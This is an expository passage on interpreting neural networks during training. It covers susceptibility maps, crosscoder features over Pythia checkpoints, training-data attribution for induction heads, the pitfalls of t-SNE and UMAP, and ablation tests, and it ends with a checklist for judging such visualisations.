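Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and we look at two tokens, the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat" and the ending "ed" in "jumped". Each head's weights are equally likely to stay the same or to be damaged by a random change. The table gives made-up effects of the damage and the resulting susceptibilities.

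| Damaged head | Average loss | Loss on "cat" | Loss on "ed" | χ for "cat" | χ for "ed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.005 | −0.02 |

With two equally likely cases, the covariance is a quarter of the product of the two changes. For head A and "cat", the average loss changes by 0.2. The loss on "cat" changes by 1.0, which is 0.8 more than the average, so χ = −(0.2 × 0.8)/4 = −0.04. Head A expresses "cat" and suppresses "ed". On a map, "cat" would be at (−0.04, 0.005) and "ed" at (0.02, −0.02).

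The word "suppresses" can be misleading, as it is for head B. Damaging B makes "cat" slightly less likely, so B helps to predict it. The susceptibility is positive only because the damage worsens the prediction of "cat" less than that of the average token.

### The rainbow serpent

The model has 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, but lacks the layers of ordinary neurons that most transformers have. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. Wang and colleagues calculated all 16 susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens in context and drew the results with UMAP. They coloured the tokens by type, such as word endings, numbers and spacing. The final drawing is a long, striped body that they call the rainbow serpent.

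| Training step | Body | Induction tokens | Spacing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Thin, with colours mixed | Mixed with the rest | Spread along the body |
| 9,000 | Colours still mixed | Mixed with the rest | Some form a separate cluster |
| 17,500 | Thicker, with colours in layers | A layer along the belly | The cluster has rejoined the body towards the tail |
| 49,900 | Clear layers | A layer along the belly | The cluster is a fin, joined to the body at both ends |

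The body is long because most of the variance lies along the first principal component, which accounts for 98.81% of it at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training. Along this component, the susceptibilities of all 16 heads rise or fall together, so tokens that most heads express are at one end and tokens that most heads suppress are at the other. The second component, which separates the belly from the back, accounts for only 2.62% at the end of training. UMAP makes the layers easy to see but doesn't show how little of the variation they account for.

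Some of the serpent's length may reflect how easy the tokens are to predict. If the model predicts a token confidently whatever happens to a head, the loss on that token hardly changes. In the two-head example, a token whose loss did not change would have a susceptibility of +0.01 for both heads. Easy tokens could therefore collect at the same end as tokens that the heads actually oppose. Plotting each token's position against its loss would show how much this matters.

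Induction tokens complete a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text, like the second "cat" in "the cat sat where the cat". The model predicts them with an induction circuit. A head in the first layer records which token came before each token, and a head in the second layer uses this to find what followed the current token last time. Earlier research located these heads in this model and found that most of the change in their behaviour happened between about training steps 8,500 and 17,500.

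In the UMAP drawings, induction tokens separate from the rest in the same period. The second principal component, which is computed without UMAP, also accounted for more of the variance among induction tokens, rising from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. In the first layer, the heads with the most weight in this component are the ones that attend to the previous and current tokens, as expected if the component reflects the induction circuit.

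The newly discovered spacing cluster contains spaces and similar tokens that follow other spacing tokens, and those further out on the fin tend to follow longer runs of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to distinguish and count spacing tokens, although they do not know how it does so. The evidence for counting is weaker than the evidence for a distinct group, because long runs of spaces may just be easier to predict. Comparing spacing tokens that have the same loss but follow runs of different lengths would help to separate the two explanations.

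The model's tokeniser also makes spaces unusually important because it has only 5,000 tokens and often treats a space as a separate token.

### Does the serpent depend on UMAP or the random start?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours that UMAP considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every version. When they plotted the first three principal components, the induction tokens still separated, but the fin disappeared. The fin must therefore depend on later components, which together account for only 1.6% of the variance. The fin is not purely a product of UMAP, though, because the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens also change with the number of spaces before them.

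Four models trained from different random starts ended up with similar layouts, including a fin, even though the heads performing a given function differed between models. The induction heads, for example, were the seventh and eighth heads of the second layer in one model and the first head of that layer in another. The spacing cluster separated from the body during training in only two of the four models. The final layout was therefore more consistent across models than its development, unless the spacing clusters in the other two separated briefly between the checkpoints shown.

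### Susceptibilities in larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, again using attention heads as the units. They used UMAP only for illustration and searched for clusters in the susceptibilities themselves. They first subtracted each token's average over all the heads, which removes the direction that makes the serpent long. Then they linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for sets with low conductance, which is the share of a set's total link strength that leads outside it. The normalised cut adds up this same ratio over groups. The algorithm removed the tokens it found in each search before searching again, and produced 510 clusters.

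Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fell into different clusters, while the letters h, u and y shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. The map therefore reflects how a token is used as well as which token it is. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members.

Gordon and colleagues also offer an explanation for the clusters. In slightly simplified form, they write a token's susceptibilities as

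$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha}s_\alpha(xy)\,\chi_\alpha-\bar\chi.$$

Here $s_\alpha(xy)$ is how strongly pattern α in the data explains why *y* follows *x*, $\chi_\alpha$ is how strongly the heads respond to that pattern, and $\bar\chi$ makes the average susceptibility zero. Early in training, $\chi_\alpha$ is close to zero for most patterns, so tokens that differ only in those patterns lie together. They move apart once the model responds to the difference. This would explain why the serpent's colours start out mixed and later form layers.

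The clusters also persist in larger models. When Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities with models of up to 1.4 billion weights, the conductance of the original clusters stayed well below 1, while random sets scored about 1. But a direct search of the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because random sampling is harder in larger models and distances become noisier with more heads. Larger models presumably distinguish more patterns, so the number of clusters is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

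All of these models were fully trained, so nobody has shown that they go through the sequence of changes that Wang and colleagues saw in the small one. Model size may not be the main obstacle, since *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates susceptibilities for a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, to remove biases from a reward model, which scores other models' answers.

### Following single neurons and heads

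Some studies still follow single neurons. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, look for neurons with an exceptionally strong influence on a model's predictions of rare tokens. They describe three groups of neurons, ranked by influence: a plateau of highly influential neurons, a range where influence falls as a power law, and a range where it falls rapidly. Under a power law, doubling a neuron's rank always divides its influence by the same number. These groups emerge during training from a uniform starting state.

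Rare-token neurons also tend to be active together and inactive when other neurons are active. A neuron map based on correlation should therefore place them close together, but it would not show their influence on rare tokens unless the neurons were coloured by that influence.

Influence always falls when neurons are ranked from most to least influential, so it helps to compare rare tokens with common ones. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that the plateau is absent for common tokens and concludes that models handle rare tokens with a distributed set of neurons rather than a separate module. Liu and colleagues describe a potential correlation with heavy-tailed weight distributions, in which very large weights are relatively common.

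*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a single attention head to explain why language models temporarily do worse than chance on a task. The head was nearly inactive when performance was at its lowest and became strongly engaged as performance recovered. In the model with 160 million weights, the share of its attention that went to the second mention of a word was:

| Training step | Share of attention |
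|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 |
| 2,000 (lowest performance) | 0.009 |
| 3,000 (recovery) | 0.849 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 |
| End of training | 0.934 |

The study chose this head for its role in the trained model, then traced it back through earlier checkpoints. This is a sensible way to find when an important head formed, but it can miss heads that did the same job earlier and then stopped. Choosing the most important head separately at each checkpoint would reveal any such change.

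### One set of features for many checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning a long list of directions, a few of which add up to approximately the activations for any token. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *The Birth of Knowledge* to follow features across checkpoints, layers and model sizes. They report that features for particular subjects appear at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

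Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint causes much the same problem as drawing a separate t-SNE map for each epoch. Feature 12 at one checkpoint need not correspond to feature 12 at the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that matching the features afterwards is error-prone, because autoencoders with different random starts learn partly different features.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, write it as

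$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta}W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b^{\theta}_{\text{dec}},$$

where $a^\theta(x)$ contains the activations for token *x* at checkpoint θ. The first formula combines the activations from every checkpoint into a single list of feature activations, $f(x)$, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second uses this list to reconstruct the activations at each checkpoint, with a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint.

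Training reduces both the reconstruction error and a penalty on feature use. The penalty grows with the length of a feature's direction, called the decoder norm, so this length shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help reconstruction. The decoder norm therefore indicates how strong the feature is at each checkpoint.

Suppose feature 12 detects plural nouns, and its direction vector is (0, 0) at step 512, (0.6, 0) at step 1,000 and (0.6, 0.8) at step 5,000. Its strength, which is the vector's length, rises from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1, and its direction turns by 53° between the last two checkpoints. If the word "teachers" activates the feature with a value of 2, the feature contributes nothing at the first checkpoint, (1.2, 0) at the second and (1.2, 1.6) at the third.

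Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. To test whether the decoder norm measures a feature's strength, they trained simple classifiers to predict whether a feature was active from the activations at one checkpoint. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with the norm, so features with larger norms were generally easier to detect.

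They then plotted the norms of 50 random features over training, each scaled to a maximum of 1. This scaling loses nothing important because only the shape of a feature's curve is meaningful, not its height, as *Learning to Read Out* notes for its own crosscoder.

### When do features appear?

Some features existed in the randomly initialised network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions before this point were nearly at right angles to those after it, and later changes in direction were more gradual. The timing is approximate because Pythia's saved checkpoints jump from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000.

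Before the turning point, the model mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. Its predictions quickly came close to these statistics, and its loss approached the lowest value achievable with them alone. A model can therefore improve rapidly while a plot of its features shows little sign of the concepts it will later use.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309 across 100 features, so complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in timing. The complexity scores also came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. Ge and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they selected features of Pythia-6.9B by fixed rules. Features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

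Induction heads in small Pythia models form much earlier, within the first few thousand steps. Model size may explain some of this difference, but the units also differ. A head can learn a general copying operation long before the network has developed all the features that use it. A claim that a model learned induction at a certain step is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which unit the researchers followed.

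Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's output. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that recognise the phrase between the noun and the verb. Removing the few dozen most important features disrupted performance, and keeping only those was enough to recover it, so the features contribute to the model's output as well as describing its activations.

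### Which features matter at which checkpoint?

A strong feature may be irrelevant to a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measure each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct answer would fall if the feature's activation were set to zero. For a crosscoder with three checkpoints, they divide the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total:

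$$\text{share at checkpoint }c=\frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1|+|\text{IE}_2|+|\text{IE}_3|}.$$

Effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would give shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Effects of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 would give the same shares, although the feature works against the correct answer at the second checkpoint. The shares show when a feature matters, but readers need the signs to tell whether it helps.

Bayazit and colleagues applied this to Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on subject–verb agreement or the similarity of the activations changed sharply. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so the turning point that Ge and colleagues found falls within this period, at about 2 billion tokens.

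The table shows some features of the Pythia model, with their shares after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The first two rows fit Bayazit and colleagues' conclusion that models move from particular word parts to more general concepts. The last row is harder to explain, because the feature seems to lose its importance and then regain it. More checkpoints would show whether this happened gradually or whether the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens was unusual.

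A crosscoder can make a feature look specific to one checkpoint when it is not. According to *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, an L1 penalty can shrink a shared feature unevenly. Bayazit and colleagues use a penalty of this kind, while Ge and colleagues use a different one. As a control, *ChronoLens* trains a second, "null" crosscoder. The real crosscoder counts as distinguishing its conditions only if it has at least twice as many condition-specific features as the null one. A similar control would be useful when comparing checkpoints.

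### Which training examples made a unit what it is?

Researchers often interpret a unit by looking at the examples that activate it most. These examples show what the unit responds to now, but they may not be the ones that formed it. If the model already predicts an example almost perfectly, training on it again hardly changes the weights, however strongly the example activates the unit. An example can also help form a unit before the unit responds to it at all.

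Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, address this question mainly for attention heads, with some preliminary work on features. They estimate how giving a training example *z* slightly more weight would change a score *f* that measures how well a head does its job:

$$I(z)=-\nabla \ell_z^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla f.$$

Both gradients cover only that head's weights. The first shows how the loss on *z* changes with those weights, and the second shows how the head's score does. The matrix *H* accounts for the curvature of the loss, because the same gradient moves the weights further where the loss is flatter. For a single weight with gradients of −2 and 3 and a curvature of 4, *I* = −(−2 × 3)/4 = 1.5, so training more on *z* would strengthen the head.

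The examples that most influenced induction heads were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX code, XML code and meaningless strings of repeated letters. The most influential 10% of examples contributed up to half of the total influence. Examples that strongly influenced one induction head also tended to influence the others.

The formula is an approximation, so Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. When training ignored the influential examples while the heads were forming, the heads developed later or more weakly. When those examples were duplicated, the heads developed faster. Ignoring or duplicating randomly chosen examples had little effect. These experiments give much stronger evidence about a unit's origin than a list of its top-activating examples does.

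But the influential examples mostly affected how soon the heads formed. Models trained with and without them eventually reached similar scores, and the heads continued to develop even when 95% of the examples in the period were randomly ignored. No small set of examples seems indispensable, because copying repeated sequences also helps predict much ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to find patterns in the influential examples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models. The 160-million-weight model gained 9.84% from text based on the smallest model's influential examples, compared with 2.56% from text based on its own.

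Interventions that slowed the development of induction heads also reduced how much the models benefited from a longer context, and those that accelerated it increased the benefit. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads help models learn from context, although they acknowledge other possible explanations. For example, repetitive text could improve several parts of the network at once. The influence formula also leaves out indirect effects, such as when an example strengthens an earlier head that the induction head depends on.

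Classical influence functions also assume that training has reached a stable minimum, which is rarely true at an intermediate checkpoint. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses Bayesian influence functions, which can be calculated at any point in training. They avoid this assumption by replacing the inverse of the curvature matrix *H* with a covariance over random changes to the weights, much as susceptibilities do. According to *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, this method scales better to large models but worse to large datasets.

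Susceptibilities can also guide changes to the training data. In a small language model, *Patterning* (2026) re-weighted the data along the second principal component of the susceptibilities, the kind of direction that separates induction tokens from the other tokens in the serpent. Depending on the re-weighting, the induction circuit formed earlier or later than usual.

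## How can one tell whether a pattern is in the network or only in the picture?

A pattern can come from UMAP's settings, the model's random start, the choice of examples, or the decision to plot single neurons, and each possibility needs its own test. Wang and colleagues tested the first two for their rainbow serpent. Even a real pattern may have no effect on the network's output, so its effect needs a separate test.

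### Gaps and distances that the projection creates

Much of the criticism of t-SNE and UMAP comes from single-cell genomics, where each point is a cell described by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection. They measured the difference between the two lists with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of all listed neighbours that appear in both. The average was more than 0.7, so a cell typically kept fewer than 14 of its 30 neighbours.

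Chari and Pachter also built an autoencoder that forces the data into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. They scored the drawings on how well they preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and sometimes better. They concluded that such drawings are counter-productive even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours in the drawing. With t-SNE and UMAP, over 90% of these neighbours were the same type as the cell, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA. The cell types came from clustering, which could have biased the comparison, but a simulated dataset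 with known types led to the same conclusion.

These results are compatible. Lause and colleagues also found that every method kept fewer than 40% of a cell's original ten neighbours. A drawing can replace most of a cell's neighbours with other cells of the same type, so it is good for finding types but poor for finding the most similar cells. Even Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration, but warns that people who don't understand it can easily misread it.

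It is harder to tell how distinct the groups really are. The silhouette score measures this by comparing a point's average distance to its own group, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other group, *b*. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, so it is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that barely differ. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP drawings than in the original data. They took this to mean that distances in high dimensions are a poor guide to cell types, but it could also mean that the drawings exaggerate the groups.

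Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that nobody can infer the strength of the original groups from a t-SNE drawing alone. The reason lies in how t-SNE calculates the affinity of point *j* to point *i*:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the points and $\sigma_i$ is a bandwidth. Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. The factor cancels, so t-SNE works from exactly the same affinities as before.

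Suppose that points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 3 units apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the two distances to √101 (10.05) and √109 (10.44), and the score falls to 0.04. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can still draw the same two clear clusters. Calculating the silhouette score from the original activations reveals the problem, but measuring neighbourhood preservation does not, because every point still has the same neighbours in the same order.

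Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally distant points, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%, and obtained very different t-SNE drawings. Neurons that are all uncorrelated are also equally far apart, because the squared distance between two z-scored profiles is 2*p*(1 − *r*), where *p* is the number of probe inputs and *r* is the correlation between the neurons. A 1% change in squared distance therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.01, while chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.02 between unrelated neurons on a probe set of 2,000 images. Bergam and colleagues designed their changes to mislead, and random noise is much less likely to produce neat clusters. Still, a t-SNE map of weakly correlated neurons deserves little trust until someone has checked the correlations.

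t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that it cannot draw one point very far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. A neuron unlike any other could therefore appear to belong to a group. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, nevertheless consider both methods suitable for finding outliers, as well as neighbours and clusters, partly because a user study found them best for identifying outliers. The two findings probably concern different kinds of outlier, since a point slightly outside its group is easier to show than one far from everything. Jeon and colleagues recommend PCA or MDS for judging distances, density or how separate two classes are.

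### When is a drawing good enough to trust?

Rauber and colleagues propose measuring a projection's quality both overall and region by region, then discarding the poor regions and relying on patterns in the good ones. Software can help with this. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a test for unreliable projections, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a package that shows where a projection distorts distances.

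Discarding regions with low scores is sensible, but a high score guarantees only that the drawing preserves the property being measured. As the example with two groups shows, a drawing can preserve every neighbour and still misrepresent the gaps.

Class labels provide a stronger check. Because t-SNE doesn't use them, classes that separate on a map of examples must also differ in the activations, though the map may exaggerate the gaps between them. This supports Rauber and colleagues' view that clear separation implies an easy task, but poor separation does not imply a hard one. Chari and Pachter found that some digits in a standard dataset were mixed together on the map, even though a classifier can tell them apart in more dimensions.

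Colours assigned by a clustering algorithm are weaker evidence that a pattern is real. Chari and Pachter point out that common single-cell software uses the same nearest-neighbour graph for both clustering and projection. The colours will then tend to match the clusters in the picture even if the graph misrepresents the data.

### Meanings that change with the examples

A neuron's apparent meaning can depend heavily on the probe set. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and found which ones activated each neuron most strongly. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to those that began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, it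 responded most to those in which characters took things out of pockets and bags.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of neurons), or random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

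| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were therefore real, but they weren't specific to neurons, and they often changed from one collection to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They explain that BERT places similar sentences close together and keeps the collections largely apart. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to come from one small region of a collection, and they resemble each other whether or not the direction is meaningful.

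Some meanings did carry over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. A word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased for 27.0% of the neuron and word pairs tested in the novels, and for 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. For 5.9% of pairs, the trend appeared in both collections and had the same direction, about twice the 3.1% expected if the trends in the two collections were unrelated.

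Later papers interpret this result differently. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) concludes that no pattern found in a single collection reflects what a neuron encodes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that "next-token neurons", each of which helps to predict one particular token, should behave more consistently because their role doesn't depend on the subject of the text. Its top examples also came from at least two parts of the Pile. These are good reasons to expect fewer illusions, though the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text.

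The direct test is to repeat the analysis on examples from a different source. Gigante and colleagues ran only a mild version of this test when they replaced held-out images with training images, because both sets contained MNIST digits. It also helps to look at examples that activate a neuron moderately, since its ten strongest responses may not be representative of the others.

### Features that no single neuron represents

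Anyone who draws a neuron map assumes that a neuron is a sensible thing to plot. This assumption can fail because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with the directions overlapping.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features of an image: red, round and striped. The neurons can output negative numbers, and each feature produces the following activations when it occurs alone.

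| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Round | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Striped | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120° apart. The next layer has one rectified linear neuron per feature, and each neuron's weights are the two numbers in its feature's row. For a red image, the "red" neuron receives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The other two each receive −0.5 and output 0. The same works for the other features, so two neurons are enough to identify any of the three.

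The drawback is that features interfere with each other when they occur together. An image that is both red and round produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). The "red" and "round" neurons each output 0.5, half the correct strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and the next layer receives nothing. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

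On a probe set with one image of each kind, the response profiles of the two neurons are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87). Their correlation is zero, so a neuron map shows two unrelated points. If you colour each neuron by the feature that activates it most, neuron 1 is "red" and neuron 2 is "round", and the network seems to ignore stripes. An example map shows that the network distinguishes all three kinds, because the images lie at the corners of a triangle, each 1.73 units from the other two.

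To test whether a feature is spread over several neurons, you can train a linear probe to read it from the whole layer and compare the probe's accuracy with that of the best single neuron. If the probe is much more accurate, the feature is probably spread out, and sparse autoencoders or crosscoders are better suited to following it. In the BERT experiment, random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, which also suggests that features can be spread over several neurons.

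But some neurons are meaningful by themselves. In the modular-addition network, each neuron carries a single frequency, although its group needs several phases to cancel the noise. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports a 2018 finding by Ukita that, in image networks, removing neurons strongly tuned to edges of a particular orientation reduced accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones. So one has to check whether a neuron is the right unit for each network and each feature.

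### Patterns that appear by chance or without training

One can repeat an analysis with a new random start for either the projection or the network's training. Rerunning the projection tests whether a pattern depends on the projection's random start. Rauber and colleagues warn that the stray points in their maps may or may not appear when t-SNE starts differently, so it would be risky to conclude much from the two 7s they found among the 1s without redrawing the map. Retraining the network tests whether the pattern is typical of such networks, which redrawing the map cannot show.

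Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much of a pattern was there before training. This comparison is essential on MNIST, because the digits already form groups in a network with random weights.

Another comparison is with a network trained on shuffled labels. If the same groups form, the correct labels cannot be responsible for them. But one can learn little about memorisation from this comparison if the network hardly learned its shuffled labels, as was probably the case in Gigante and colleagues' experiment.

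One can also shuffle the labels used for colouring without changing the network. This would be a useful check on Rauber and colleagues' finding that the best neurons for each digit sit next to each other. Suppose 50 neurons in a layer are near-copies, and someone picks 200 images at random and calls them "8s". If one of the copies correlates slightly with this label, so will the other 49. The highest-scoring neurons could then sit together on the map even though these "8s" have nothing in common for a neuron to detect.

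A reader could spot the mistake from the size of the scores. With 2,000 images, a chance correlation is typically about 0.02, far below that of a neuron that really detects 8s. But the difference would not be visible in Rauber and colleagues' map of all ten digits, because the scores are normalised, which would make the colours for a meaningless class as strong as those for a real one. Reporting the raw scores beside the map, along with the scores for shuffled labels, would solve the problem.

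### Groups that do not matter to the output

A group of neurons can be real and still make little difference to what the network does. Researchers test for this by ablation, which means silencing the neurons and measuring how much accuracy falls.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used ablation to test whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured a neuron's class selectivity by taking its average activation for the class that activates it most, subtracting its average for all other classes, and dividing the difference by the sum of the two averages. For example, averages of 3 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.5.

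Selective neurons were no more important than others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. This relationship came almost entirely from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that removing any one neuron usually had little effect. The colours on a neuron map draw attention to selective neurons, but pale ones may be just as important.

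However, removing neurons one at a time can underestimate their importance. If two neurons carry the same information, the network can do without either one but not without both. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes experiments that removed many neurons together and suggested that selectivity is beneficial after all. A tight group on a neuron map may consist of neurons that can replace each other, so removing only one of them may not show how much the group matters.

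Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. Networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. This is stronger evidence than ablation alone because the networks could learn another solution.

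One can test a group of neurons visible on a map by removing the whole group and comparing the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Accuracy should be measured separately for each class, because overall accuracy could hide improvements in some classes. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes two studies in which removing neurons specific to one class sometimes improved the detection of an unrelated class. It also describes Morcos and colleagues' finding that networks trained on shuffled labels are more sensitive to the removal of many neurons, so ablation can provide evidence of memorisation without any visualisation.

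It also helps to compare examples where a unit is active with examples where it is not. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* did this for attention heads associated with particular tokens. Removing a head lowered the probability of its token more when the head had been active, as one would expect if the head helps to predict that token.

### Do the maps help people make better decisions?

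A low-dimensional drawing can be accurate without being useful. User studies of these drawings are relatively rare, according to de Bodt and colleagues. The few they cite show that the best method depends on the task and that people tend to use the methods as black boxes. People also prefer eye-catching drawings, and how eye-catching a drawing is depends partly on how well its classes separate. This is a concern for t-SNE and UMAP because exaggerated gaps could make a drawing more popular as well as less accurate.

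Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and found t-SNE in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Many used these methods for unsuitable tasks, such as judging the distance between clusters, and over 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of projection. Interviews with 12 people who use such methods suggested that the main cause was a limited understanding of how the methods work. The misuse continued despite warnings in widely read guides to both methods.

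The evidence for tools that show training is limited in a different way. DeepEyes was evaluated through case studies, NeuroViz through usability ratings, and ConceptEvo through a study of whether its groups made sense to people. None of these evaluations compared the decisions of designers who had the maps with those of designers who did not. The tumour network comes closest, because its designers had needed several blind modifications to reach the conclusion that DeepEyes suggested, but it is one case without a controlled comparison. A better study would give some designers a map and others only the error curves and the accuracy for each class, then ask both groups to find mislabelled images or shrink a network without losing accuracy.

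### Checks for a reader faced with such a picture

1. Find out what each point represents, how the map defines similarity, and which projection method drew it.
2. Look for the same groups and gaps in the original activations, using a measure such as the silhouette score.
3. Redraw the map with different settings, another random start and a second projection method.
4. Repeat the analysis with examples from a different source.
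5. Test whether a linear probe on the whole layer reads the feature better than any single neuron does.
6. Compare the result with an untrained network and with shuffled labels.
7. Train the network again from several random starts.
8. Remove the neurons in the group, and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size.
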